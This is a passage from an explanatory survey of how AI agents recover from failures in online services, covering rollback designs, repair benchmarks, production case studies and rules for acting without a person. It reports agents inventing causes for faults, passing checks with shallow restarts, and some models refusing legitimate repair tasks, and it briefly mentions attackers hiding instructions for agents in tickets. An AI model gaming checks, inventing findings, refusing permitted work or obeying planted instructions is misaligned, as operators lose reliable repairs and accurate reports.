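In the hotel case, the checker would link the restored payment request to the one already authorised, and the harness would reuse that authorisation instead of creating another.

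Zheng, Song and colleagues used a computer proof checker to prove the central part of the method correct. For tasks with 2 to 128 possible results, accepted checks took 0.11 to 53.47 milliseconds, though these tests timed the checks rather than agents doing real work. The guarantee holds only if every tool request passes through the harness and someone has described the task's possible steps and rules in advance. It covers only what the harness authorises, so the payment service still needs an idempotency key in case the network delivers one request twice.

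### Repairing the damage with the agent's tools

These systems have to be in place before the agent acts. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) instead checks for damage after each action and has the agent repair it. Each rule specifies which tool triggers a check, what counts as an incident and how to respond. One rule checks whether the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If so, the agent deletes the copy, confirms that no other sensitive files are exposed and abandons its original task.

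The agent then writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. The rule applies to the agent's plans, so it can block the action before it happens. In the example, the rule blocks any plan to copy files from system folders to user folders. This is much broader than the original incident and could also stop the agent from copying a harmless file.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5, a 2025 model, on agents that write code, operate in a simulated home or use a web browser. The totals below are sums of their results for each type of risk.

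| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Repeat prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of 122 scored | 535 (94%) |
| Simulated home | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Web browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

The perfect repair score for code excludes 445 of the 567 incidents, because the researchers judged those types of damage irreversible. AIR can detect that an agent has published a sensitive file, but it can't make the file secret again. The researchers also wrote the rules using descriptions of the same risks they tested. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, detection rates ranged from 85% to 96%.

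AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, though the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 tasks. The checks made safe tasks take 1.44 times as long in the simulated home and 1.40 times as long in the browser. After an incident, writing the new rule took 36 to 94 seconds on average, depending on the type of agent.

AIR could detect the second hotel charge and request a refund. It might then write a rule to look for an existing charge before paying. Li's results show that this rule would still fail if the first payment arrived late.

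### When the plan is wrong

Restoring state also doesn't help if the agent then repeats its mistake. Suppose the meeting is on 12 May, but the agent misread the date as 21 May at the start. Every later checkpoint contains the wrong date, so if the agent is restored to just before the payment, it will book the wrong night again. If it is restored to a point before it read the email, the same model may well misread the date again. In Wang and colleagues' sample of 95 failed runs, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have repeated.

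The agent therefore needs new information as well as an earlier state. In AgentRewind, the note about the failed attempt provides that information. Without the note, success on the 82 tasks fell from 87.8% to 51.2%, which was worse than not rewinding.

Those tasks also gave the agent unusually good feedback, because an automatic check reported the first unmet requirement after each submission. But if an agent books a hotel room for the wrong night, the hotel accepts the booking. The agent would then have no reason to rewind, and if it rewound for another reason, its note might repeat the wrong date.

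## Can AI agents repair the services they look after?

Like an agent that books a trip, an agent that looks after an online service can't undo everything it does. It also has to find a fault that someone else introduced, usually while the system is already failing and thousands of people may be using it.

### From alarm to repair

One example is the payment service described earlier, whose new release gradually fills its memory. Zhao and colleagues attribute the leak to a cache with no size limit. As memory runs out, the program keeps pausing to look for space it can free, which slows payments and sets off the retries.

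Suppose each running copy of the service handles 100 payments a second, and each payment leaves 10 kilobytes in the cache. The cache grows by 1 megabyte a second and fills 4 gigabytes of memory in about 67 minutes. When an alarm goes off, the agent has five jobs:

1. Triage: group the alarms about slow payments, slow checkouts and abandoned orders into one incident, judge how urgent it is, and decide which team owns it.
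2. Localisation: find the component at fault. Checkout reports the most errors, but records of individual requests show that they spend their time waiting for the payment service.
3. Diagnosis: explain the fault. Memory use started to climb when the new release went live, and only on copies running that release.
4. Mitigation: restore service, for example with a restart or a rollback.
5. Verification: check that payments succeed at normal speed and that the backlog of orders has cleared.

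Zhao and colleagues define a root cause as the earliest condition in the chain of events that an operator could have acted on. In this case, the root cause is the release, because it led to both the slow payments and the retries.

A restart empties the cache, so payments soon work again. But the faulty release is still running, and the cache fills up in another 67 minutes, or sooner if retries add to the traffic. An agent that checked the service five minutes after the restart would find nothing wrong. Rolling back to the previous release removes the leak, so memory use stays level. A developer still has to fix the code, but customers can pay in the meantime.

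A restart may still be the right first step. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) points out that operators usually restore service first and analyse the root cause later. If a restart keeps payments working for an hour, that could be long enough to find the faulty release. But an automatic system might close the incident as soon as the alarm clears, before the faulty release is found.

A rollback may not be enough either, because retries can keep a service overloaded after the original cause has gone. Engineers call this a metastable failure. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) creates one in a hotel-booking application by making its components wait only 50 milliseconds for a reply and retry up to 30 times. At 3,000 requests a second, a brief shortage of processing power makes requests time out, and the retries then keep the application overloaded. If the payment service got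 into this state, the agent would also have to limit retries or turn some traffic away.

### Benchmark results for diagnosis

In some benchmarks, an agent must find the cause of a failure from recorded data. Early results were poor. OpenRCA, published in 2025, contains 335 failures and more than 68 gigabytes of data, and the best score Zhao and colleagues found for it was 11.34%.

Its successor, OpenRCA 2.0, grades the parts of a diagnosis separately. Zhao and colleagues report that accuracy was 76.0% for naming the right service, 61.5% for also tracing a verified path from the fault to the symptoms, and 20.7% for finding the complete set of root causes. These differences matter for repair because an agent that knows only that the payment service is at fault can't tell whether to restart it or roll it back.

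ORCA-bench also tests whether agents invent faults, by including 195 cases in which nothing is wrong alongside 884 incidents. According to *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), the weakest model tested on the benchmark gave an implausible, invented cause in 40% of its reports.

Other benchmarks run a live system and inject faults into it, so the agent can investigate and attempt a repair. AIOpsLab and ITBench, both from 2025, work this way. SREGym, which Clark and colleagues published in May 2026, includes problems from both and adds harder ones, for a total of 90. It can also add noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a program that crashes and restarts by itself.

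The table shows results for two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and for STRATUS, a system designed for operations work. Each attempted every problem three times.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | With noise | Successful repair | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% | 63.7% | 61.9% |
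| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% | 40.4% | 41.9% |

These models date from early 2026 or before, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the diagnoses, including those by agents that used the same model. It agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses, so its grading was probably reliable enough for these comparisons.

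Noise made diagnosis worse for every agent. Clark and colleagues found that the agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure, even when it was only noise. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it was unrelated to the disturbance the agent was investigating.

The agents also tended to miss faults below the level of the application. In one problem, where a disk intermittently failed to read data, Claude Code and STRATUS blamed the application's error handling in every run and never suggested examining the disk. Without noise, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench, but only 28.2% of the 13 problems with kinds of failure that those benchmarks lack. With noise, its score on the 13 rose to 48.7%. Noise is unlikely to have helped, so results from so few problems probably depend a good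 deal on chance.

### Benchmark results for repair

A correct diagnosis makes a successful repair more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In SREGym, agents repaired 68% to 89% of the failures they had diagnosed correctly and 22% to 62% of those they had diagnosed wrongly. For STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and no noise, about 30% of successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis.

Clark and colleagues give two explanations. An agent may recognise a symptom and apply the usual remedy without understanding the cause, or it may notice that the failure persists, form a new hypothesis and try again. Either can produce a good repair, but an agent that applies the usual remedy might restart the leaking payment service without fixing the leak.

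A benchmark that checks only whether the alarm has cleared can pass an agent that restarts a component without fixing the defect. In ITBench, a program that just keeps restarting components can pass 8 of 18 repair problems this way. SREGym checks both that the system is healthy and that the fault is gone.

Fu and colleagues apply stricter tests in Incident-Arena, which they published in October 2026. It has 20 repair tasks in three realistic applications, including an online shop and a workplace chat service. An agent has an hour to make a repair and must pass two checks:

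- After the agent stops, traffic continues for three minutes while the verifier measures errors, delays and completed requests.
- The verifier restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds. It also confirms that the agent has not damaged protected data or changed anything outside the task's scope.

Restarting the payment service could pass the three-minute check, since the leak takes over an hour to fill the memory. The other check is meant to catch repairs that don't last. It also fails shortcuts such as deleting a queue of waiting requests to make a service look faster.

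Ten agent configurations, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Zhipu, were tested in 3,000 trials, and the best passed 64.3% of its trials. With only 20 tasks, the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. Some models occasionally refused a task because of their cybersecurity safeguards. Fu and colleagues retried these cases up to three times and counted them as failures if the model still refused, which seems fair, since a service stays down if its agent refuses to repair it.

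Human engineers may do much better than AI agents, at least on databases. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, where human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems in a live database, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. They also cite R2Act, where 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. This failure rate is higher than in SREGym, so how often a good diagnosis leads to a good repair seems to depend heavily on the tasks and how strictly researchers judge the repair.

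Most of these benchmarks present one incident at a time, but a real agent may face several at once. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) tests an agent over a long run with many alerts. It scores whether the agent matches alerts to incidents, finds the responsible service and fixes the fault.

Scores also depend on how many attempts an agent gets. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) reports that its agents solved 66.3% of 86 AIOpsLab tasks, compared with 41.9% for the best earlier system. The paper counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. By that measure, an agent with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would solve 67% of tasks if the attempts were independent. On 63 of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 41.3%. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on the other 23 tasks averaged 42.9% on the same 63 in single runs. AIOpsLab's tasks range from detection to repair,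 so none of these figures measures repair alone.

In a real outage, a failed attempt can make the next one harder, so five attempts are useful only if the agent can undo the ones that fail.

### How STRATUS undoes a failed repair

STRATUS has separate agents for detection, diagnosis, mitigation and undoing. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read data. The mitigation agent can change the system, but its changes must not leave the system worse than before. Chen and colleagues call this rule transactional no-regression, and define a system's severity as

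μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

where *A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service commitments, such as a promised response time, and *L* the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w* reflect how much each matters. A complete crash has infinite severity. Each repair attempt then has three steps:

1. STRATUS records the state of the system and its severity.
2. The mitigation agent runs its plan, which can contain at most 20 commands.
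3. STRATUS measures the severity again. If it is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses them.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, moving work off a machine temporarily raises the severity from 12 to 18, but it then falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, the agent stops a service, installs a faulty version and restarts it. The severity rises from 15 to 30, so STRATUS restores the earlier state.

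Before each change, STRATUS saves the current state of whatever the change will affect to a stack, and the undo agent restores the newest entry first. If STRATUS changes a service's settings twice and then deletes one of its running copies, the undo agent restores the copy, then reverses the second change, then the first. Kubernetes, which manages the services, makes this easier because it works from a written description of the intended system. Once the undo agent restores the old description, Kubernetes changes the running system to match. STRATUS rejects actions it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

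Chen and colleagues prove that the severity after each repair attempt is never higher than when STRATUS first detected the failure. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undoing changes restores the earlier state exactly. A limit of 20 commands keeps each attempt short.

Exact restoration is the hardest of these conditions to meet. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that data inside applications and interactions with outside services may need compensating actions instead. The agent also can't control traffic. In a metastable failure, restoring the old settings wouldn't remove the retries that built up during the attempted repair.

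The guarantee also doesn't cover severity during an attempt. In the example with the faulty version, customers would have had worse service until the undo finished, even though the recorded severity is 15 before and after the attempt. The rule also prevents only harm that the formula measures. STRATUS would therefore accept a restart of the leaking payment service, because the alerts would clear and the severity would fall.

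On AIOpsLab and ITBench, STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents. Those tests used three 2024 models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3. On SREGym without noise, STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest repair rate, which Clark and colleagues attribute to its ability to undo and retry. STRATUS averaged 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one.

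STRATUS beat Claude Code with the same model by only 2.9 percentage points over 270 runs each, which could be chance. With noise, STRATUS did 15.2 points worse. Undoing failed repairs is still valuable for safety, but these results don't show that it makes an agent better at repair overall.

### Which systems may act, and how well researchers have tested them

Unlike most similar systems, STRATUS is allowed to change the service it looks after. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 operations systems that use language models and classified each by what it did in its evaluation. Fourteen advised a person, who decided what to do. Six investigated problems using queries they chose themselves, but couldn't change the service. None carried out actions after a person approved them. Only STRATUS and Nissist, a system from 2024, could make changes without a new human decision.

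Zhao and colleagues also apply the evidence grades mentioned earlier to each system.

| Grade | Type of test | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | None, only a design | That the idea is feasible on paper |
| E1 | Benchmark | Which system is more accurate on that benchmark |
| E2 | Replay of past incidents | Accuracy on realistic incidents, with hindsight |
| E3 | User study or deployment | That people use the system |
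| E4 | Controlled comparison in production | Whether it improves recovery, and at what cost |

STRATUS has E1 evidence. Nissist carries out the troubleshooting-guide steps that its software supports and leaves the rest to engineers. It has E3 evidence from a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. Neither system has undergone a controlled comparison in production. The only E4 evidence Zhao and colleagues found was for Narya, Azure's failure predictor, which chooses from a short list of actions and doesn't use a language model.

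The grades apply to individual components. If a company uses a program to collect diagnostic data in production but tests the language model only on old incidents, the evidence for the model is still graded E2.

Of the 22 systems, 21 date from 2025 or earlier, so the survey is a better guide to published research than to what companies use now. But Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, which draws on 185 sources, with searches up to August 2026. They found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less complete evidence for agents that change a system.

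### Microsoft's network agents

The boldest published results for automatic repair in production come from Microsoft. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, June 2026) describes agents that repair network equipment such as routers and firewalls. Malik works in Azure's networking group, although the paper names the operator only as "a major cloud provider".

One agent classifies an incident and decides whether the system can handle it. Another writes a repair plan, using playbooks based on how engineers solved similar incidents. A third carries out the plan, and a fourth checks the result, watches for the problem to return and triggers a rollback if the repair fails. The system gives agents more authority as their record improves and takes it away after failures.

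Malik reports that the agents resolve over 90% of incidents with well-understood causes, in minutes instead of hours. They take unnecessary action in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of these actions visibly affected customers.

The paper gives no incident counts, which makes the figures hard to interpret. If well-understood failures are 30% of all incidents, a 90% success rate on them means the agents resolve 27% of the total. The safety record is also hard to judge without counts. If none of 100 unnecessary actions harmed customers, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3%, compared with about 0.03% if there were 10,000 such actions.

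This is E3 evidence under Zhao and colleagues' grading scheme. It shows that a large operator uses the agents, but not how much they improve recovery. Engineers still handle the unfamiliar failures, which probably take longer to resolve no matter who handles them, so comparing the agents' recovery times with the engineers' could exaggerate the benefit. Microsoft could obtain E4 evidence by randomly assigning some well-understood incidents to agents and others to engineers, then comparing recovery times and side effects.

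### Kiro's agent leaves the decision to an engineer

Amazon's Kiro team runs a service that connects its coding tools to language models from several companies. When an alarm opens a ticket, an agent investigates and posts a diagnosis with supporting evidence. The agent has read-only access to Amazon's cloud accounts.

Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when a model's responses were stopping partway through. The agent posted its diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It had narrowed the cause to two possibilities, a software bug or a problem with adding capacity, and it recommended next steps. This saved a lot of investigation, but the on-call engineer read the evidence and made the decision.

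The agent uses 96.9% of its tool calls to read data. It has 107 playbooks but loads only the one that fits the ticket, so that the others don't fill its context. For difficult judgments, the system queries models from three providers and gathers more evidence if their answers differ.

A week before the Sunday alarm, another new model seemed to be running out of capacity everywhere. The agent matched each error to the servers that had handled the request and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two isolated groups of servers. Further checks revealed a bug in software the service depended on. An agent that looked only at the total number of errors might have recommended adding capacity everywhere.

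This is also E3 evidence, and it covers only diagnosis. Two successful investigations don't show how often the agent is wrong, but a wrong diagnosis does less harm here because an engineer reviews it before anyone acts.

### Claude in Anthropic's incident response

Anthropic's reliability engineers also use an agent to investigate incidents. One of them, Palcuie, described its mistakes in some detail in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the QCon London conference in March 2026. Palcuie concluded that Claude could not fix Anthropic's incidents by itself.

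Palcuie considers Claude superhuman at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, errors were rising on Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude traced them to a failure in image processing. It found about 200 accounts sending requests with exactly 22 images each. It then found roughly 4,000 accounts created similarly, most of which had not yet sent anything, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie would have reported a software bug without calling in the account abuse team.

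Claude is much less reliable at working out what caused what. Palcuie's main example involves the KV cache, where a language model stores its intermediate calculations for text it has already processed. If servers lose this cache, they have to process many prompts again. On the graphs, requests roughly double when errors appear, and later both fall together. The lost cache had created the extra work, but Claude repeatedly concluded that demand had risen and that Anthropic needed more servers.

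Palcuie corrected this mistake six or seven times. Adding the explanation to Claude's standing instructions helped it with lost caches, but it then misjudged other incidents. Palcuie gives no error rate in the talk, and newer models may do better. Still, this experience shows that a lesson added to a playbook after one incident can mislead an agent in the next.

The payment service could cause the same confusion because its traffic also rises as it fails. An agent could tell retries from real demand by comparing the number of requests with the number of orders. If customers place 100 orders a second but the payment service receives 250 requests a second, most of the traffic is retries, and adding servers would not fix the leak.

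Changing the system can also help test a suspected cause. If a recent release looks suspicious and rollback is easy, Palcuie recommends rolling it back and checking whether the errors fall. But rolling back also restarts the service, and with a slow leak, a restart alone would make the errors fall at first. The agent would therefore have to keep watching for longer than the 67 minutes the cache takes to fill.

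## Which failures are suitable for recovery without a person?

Whether a failure is suitable for automatic recovery depends on the remedy as well as the fault, because some remedies are harder to undo than others. If an agent wrongly rolls back a payment service's new release, engineers can redeploy it within minutes, but if the agent deletes a backlog of orders to clear a queue, the orders may be lost permanently.

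### Six tests

A type of failure suits recovery without a person if it passes six tests:

1. Monitoring recognises it reliably. A crashed process is easy to recognise, but a slightly less accurate language model isn't.
2. It has a known remedy, which engineers have used successfully before.
3. The remedy is reversible, or harmless if repeated. Limiting a service to 100 requests a second twice has the same effect as doing it once, while adding 100 servers twice doesn't.
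4. The remedy has a limited blast radius, which is the set of machines, services or users it could affect if it goes wrong.
5. Something other than the repairing agent can check that the remedy worked, such as a test order in an online shop.
6. Waiting for a person is costly. A broken weekly report can usually wait until morning.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) sets out similar conditions for letting AI act alone in software security, and adds that someone must have measured how good the independent check is. It also argues that people who have to approve a great many actions stop examining them properly, and that auditing a sample would catch more mistakes.

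A restart only partly passes these tests. It is usually harmless to repeat, but nobody can undo it, because it erases whatever the process held in memory. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes GuardedAct, a controller that scores how safely it could reverse each possible repair:

score = 1 − (B/B_max)(1 − r)

*B* is the repair's blast radius, *B*_max is the largest blast radius among the repairs being considered, and *r* is how reversible that type of repair is, from 0 to 1. Based on 30 past recoveries, *r* is 0.90 for a configuration rollback and 0.10 for a restart. By default, GuardedAct carries out a repair if its score is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person. A configuration rollback always meets this threshold, but a restart does so only if its blast radius is at most 44% of *B*_max.

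A system that compares repairs only with each other may ask a person about a small repair but not a large one. When the only options are restarting one server or two, GuardedAct sends both to a person, but it could restart 4,000 servers without asking if another option would affect 10,000. The network agents that Malik describes avoid this problem with a fixed limit, and pass any repair that exceeds it to an engineer.

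### When to act without waiting

These tests don't settle how sure an agent must be before it acts. On average, acting immediately is better than waiting for a person when

p·L·Δt > (1 − p)·H

where *p* is the chance that the action is right, *L* the loss per minute, Δt the minutes saved and *H* the harm done by a wrong action. Suppose an outage costs $1,000 a minute, an automatic repair would save 60 minutes, and it is right 95% of the time. Acting immediately saves an average of 0.95 × $60,000, or $57,000. The break-even harm is $57,000/0.05, or $1.14 million.

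The same rule gives the minimum chance of being right:

p > H/(H + L·Δt)

If an unnecessary restart adds five minutes of downtime, *H* is $5,000, and restarting is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 7.7% chance of being right. If a wrong deletion would destroy records worth $10 million, the agent must be more than 99.4% sure that deleting is right. In the same outage, an agent could therefore reasonably restart the service on a guess but need a person's approval to delete anything.

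The rule assumes that the person never makes a harmful mistake. If people choose the same wrong action 3% of the time, automation adds only two percentage points of risk, and the break-even harm rises from $1.14 million to $2.85 million. Like the earlier rule for warnings, this rule uses averages, so a company that couldn't survive a $10 million loss should demand more certainty.

An agent can also gather more evidence before deciding. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) treats repair as a choice between acting, escalating to a person, gathering evidence and doing nothing. If a five-minute check raised *p* from 0.95 to 0.99, the break-even harm would rise to about $5.4 million, even though the repair would then save only 55 minutes.

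### Why rare failures are the hardest to judge

The hardest number to estimate is usually *p*, especially for rare failures. If a repair has worked in all of 1,000 past cases, its true success rate is probably at least 99.7% (the lower 95% confidence limit). If it has worked in all of ten cases, that limit is only 74%. For the $1,000-a-minute outage, the break-even harm is about $20 million using the 99.7% limit, but about $170,000 using the 74% limit.

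A good overall record can hide poor performance on rare incidents. An agent that is right in 98% of 950 common incidents and 40% of 50 rare ones is right about 95% of the time overall. The break-even harm is $1.14 million at the overall rate, but only $40,000 for the rare incidents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends keeping a separate record for each type of action, so that success with one type doesn't count toward another.

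The record can also make an agent look better than it is if it includes only the actions that went ahead. Suppose an agent proposes 100 repairs, engineers reject 20 bad ones, and 76 of the other 80 work. The recorded success rate is 95%, but the agent would have been right only 76% of the time on its own. Approval rates can mislead too, because busy reviewers may approve familiar proposals without much thought. If engineers approve more proposals unchanged but then roll back more of them, the agent shouldn't get more authority.

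### GPU error codes as an example

GPU faults are among the easiest failures to classify because many of the driver's XID error codes have an established response. The table combines Lablup's classification with advice from NVIDIA's *GPU Node Triage* and *Xid Errors*.

| Code | What it reports | Repair | What the scheduler does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Program used an invalid memory address | Application restart | Retries the job without excluding the server |
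| 43 | Software fault stopped the program, but the GPU is healthy | Application restart | Retries the job without excluding the server |
| 94 | Memory error confined to one application | Application restart, then a GPU reset when convenient | Retries the job without excluding the server |
| 95 | Memory error that affects several applications | GPU reset or server reboot | Keeps applications off the GPU until the repair is done |
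| 119 | GPU's control processor didn't respond in time | GPU reset | Isolates the server and moves the job to a spare |
| 145, 149 | Error in NVLink, the connection between GPUs | GPU reset | Isolates the server and moves the job to a spare |
| 64 | GPU failed to record a memory-row replacement | Immediate server reboot | Keeps work off the server until it has rebooted |
| 79 | Server lost contact with the GPU | Server reboot, or removal and a report to the vendor | Isolates the server and moves the job to a spare |

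The advice for codes 64 and 95 is for NVIDIA's older A100 GPUs, while Lablup's cluster used B200s.

NVIDIA's open-source repair system, NVSentinel, automates this process for clusters managed by Kubernetes:

1. A monitor finds the code in the system log and looks up the response in NVIDIA's catalogue, as NVIDIA's *Syslog Health Monitor* explains.
2. NVSentinel cordons the server, which means that the scheduler places no new work there.
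3. It drains the server by moving the current work away or letting it finish.
4. It resets the GPU or reboots the server. According to NVIDIA's *NVSentinel Overview*, a reset takes seconds instead of minutes and leaves the server's other GPUs running.
5. If the health checks pass, the server returns to service.

The catalogue needs careful rules because a code may not identify the cause. For example, when one GPU fails, a healthy GPU connected to it may report an NVLink error, code 74, because the link went down. Resetting the healthy GPU would not repair the broken one. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* therefore tells operators to check combinations of codes first and, in some cases, to follow the recovery action reported in an accompanying code 154.

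Repeated errors also help to identify the cause. NVIDIA's *Health Events Analyzer Configuration* calls for hardware diagnostics after two code 31 errors on the same GPU within 24 hours. If the errors occur on different GPUs, the program is probably at fault, and the rule recommends no hardware repair. If NVSentinel has repaired the same server five times in seven days, it refers the server to support, and a person has to clear the warning.

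The right response to code 79 is less clear. Lablup classifies it as requiring a reboot, but Lablup's suggested improvements would stop retries and notify an operator. NVIDIA's triage guide advises draining the server and reporting the problem. Handing the problem to a person seems safer, because the cause is often a hardware fault in the GPU's connection to the server, which a reboot may not fix. On Lablup's cluster, server gpu071 reported code 79 on 20 October 2025 and again on 9 November.

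Error codes also miss many failures. On Lablup's cluster, even a perfect response to every code would have covered fewer than half of the failures. NVIDIA reports that NVSentinel runs on clusters totalling about 40,000 GPUs and typically completes repairs in minutes instead of hours or days. NVIDIA does not report how many repairs succeed or were unnecessary.

### Classifying other failures

The table below applies the six tests to common failures in AI systems and the services that agents look after.

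| Failure | Signal | Usual remedy | Suitable without a person? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed process | Exit code or missing heartbeat | Restart from saved state | Yes, for a few attempts | Easy to recognise and check |
| Transient network fault | Short-lived timeouts | Wait, then retry | Yes, if repeated requests are harmless | Often clears without a repair |
| Dead hardware | Error code or missing device | Move work to a spare | Yes, but a person replaces the part | Software can't replace a broken part |
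| Bad release | Errors start after an update | Roll back | Usually | The old version worked, but may not read data written by the new one |
| Overload | Long queues and slow responses | Limit requests or add servers | Within fixed limits | Retries can look like real demand |
| Slow machine | Slower than its peers | Replace now, test later | Yes, if there are enough spares | A false alarm costs little |
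| Silent corruption | Invalid values or results that don't match | Remove the machine and return to an older checkpoint | Partly | Detection is unreliable, and recent checkpoints may be corrupted |
| Model drift | Unfamiliar inputs or lower accuracy | Use a fallback, then retrain | Fallback yes, retraining only with checks | New training data may contain the model's own mistakes |
| Wrong plan | Failed check or lack of progress | Get new information and replan | Only with an independent check | The agent may repeat its mistake |
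| Data loss | Missing or inconsistent records | Stop changes and restore a backup | Stopping changes only | A restore can erase newer records |
| Suspected attack | Unusual access or altered files | Isolate and preserve evidence | Isolation only | A restart destroys evidence |

The most suitable failures are also common, at least in training. ByteDance resolved 55% of the failures in its largest jobs by either removing a machine that had failed a real-time check or retrying. The table is only a starting point, because the same failure can need different treatment in different systems. For example, a crashed process is a poor candidate for an automatic restart if it was partway through sending payments, because restarting it can't reverse the payments already sent.

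Bilal and colleagues propose a risk score for changes to a computer network. The score increases with the blast radius, the novelty of the change and the share of the affected configuration that tests don't cover. An agent may act alone only if the score is below a limit. The proposal has no measured weights, but it is useful for the fifth test because a repair can pass every available check if none of them examines the part that changed.

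### Failures with a shared cause

Replacing a machine with a standby may be a suitable repair when one machine breaks, but not when 32 go offline together. ByteDance estimates that a 1,024-machine job needs four standbys, but this assumes that machines fail independently, and a single switch reboot disconnects 32 at once. Replacing those machines would also be unnecessary, because they are healthy and will reconnect when the switch is back.

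The number of simultaneous failures is useful evidence of their cause. A controller can reasonably replace a single server that stops responding, but if a whole rack stops, the cause is more likely to be the rack's power supply or network, and the controller should check those before using up its spares. NVSentinel has a safeguard that stops it from isolating large numbers of servers during such an event. Before taking a device out of service, Malik's agents check that the network has enough spare capacity and that no other work in progress would make the effects worse.

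### Attacks and unclear goals

Some attacks look like ordinary faults. For example, an intruder's program might use so much processing power that a service appears overloaded. Adding servers would give the intruder more machines to use. A restart might stop the program for a while, but it would also erase any evidence in memory of how the intruder got in.

An automatic system should therefore isolate the machine from the network and leave it running until someone has copied its memory and logs. Repair systems may not preserve evidence by default, even for ordinary faults. NVSentinel can collect logs before a repair, but the sample settings in NVIDIA's *Fault Remediation* have this turned off. If log collection is turned on, those settings allow up to ten minutes for it, which could cost up to $10,000 in the earlier example if the service stayed down during that time.

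Attackers also make *p* unreliable. A repair that was right in 99% of past faults may be wrong every time if someone learns to trigger it deliberately. If false error messages are enough to isolate a server, an attacker could use the recovery system to shut down healthy ones. Bilal and colleagues recommend comparing evidence from several sources and not acting when it is too weak. They also warn that attackers can hide instructions for an agent in support tickets or repair guides.

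When a goal is unclear, an agent can carry out a repair correctly and still do the wrong thing. Suppose a company's policy keeps contractors out of its finance system but lets auditors in. An agent has to restore the access rules after a faulty update, and one auditor is also a contractor. Either blocking or admitting that person would fit the policy.

Bilal and colleagues propose that if two changes pass every existing check but would treat some traffic differently, the agent should ask a person which is right instead of choosing a reasonable default. It should record the answer before changing anything. More attempts or a more accurate model wouldn't help, because the policy doesn't contain the answer.

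### When the recovery system fails

Recovery systems can fail too. NVSentinel's modules coordinate through a shared database and Kubernetes, so if the database fails, they can't pass on new faults. NVSentinel marks a repair as failed when it doesn't support that repair or can't create a request for it. NVIDIA's *Runbook* explains how an engineer can then investigate.

A recovery system that stops unnoticed is more dangerous. The services it manages may run normally for weeks, so operators discover the problem only when a server fails and isn't recovered. A heartbeat to a separate monitor can reveal this, as long as the monitor runs on different machines and can alert a person by a route that doesn't depend on the failed system.

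### Partial autonomy

In partial autonomy, software carries out the urgent, low-risk steps of a repair and leaves the rest to a person. For example, software could isolate a server that has reported code 79, move the training job to a spare and resume it from a checkpoint. An engineer could examine the GPU the next day.

This works well because waiting costs much less once service is restored. Suppose each GPU costs $3 an hour. A stopped job on 60 servers with eight GPUs each wastes $24 a minute. Once the job has moved to a spare, only the broken server is idle, which wastes 40 cents a minute, or $576 a day. *L* in the decision rule is then 60 times smaller, so there is much less reason to risk a wrong permanent repair.

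Software can also contain other failures while people decide on the repair. It can stop changes to a damaged database while a person chooses which backup to restore, or replace a drifting model with a fallback while engineers check the retrained version.

Operators can also extend automation gradually. NVIDIA's *Automate Kubernetes AI Cluster Health with NVSentinel* describes three options: monitoring only, automatic cordoning and draining, and full repair. Only monitoring is on by default, although NVIDIA uses full repair on its own clusters. Operators can test a new rule by recording what it would have done without letting it act. Zhao and colleagues expect agents to gain authority through many small sets of reversible actions, rather than through broad access granted to one agent. One such set might let an agent restart a particular service but not run arbitrary commands.

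Software can isolate a faulty server, but people still have to repair it. Between 20 and 25 October 2025, three servers in Lablup's cluster reported error codes that call for isolation, and the cluster had three spares. If software had isolated those servers and nobody had repaired them, leaving no spares, the next server to need isolation would have stopped the training job.

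## How does automatic recovery make a failure worse?

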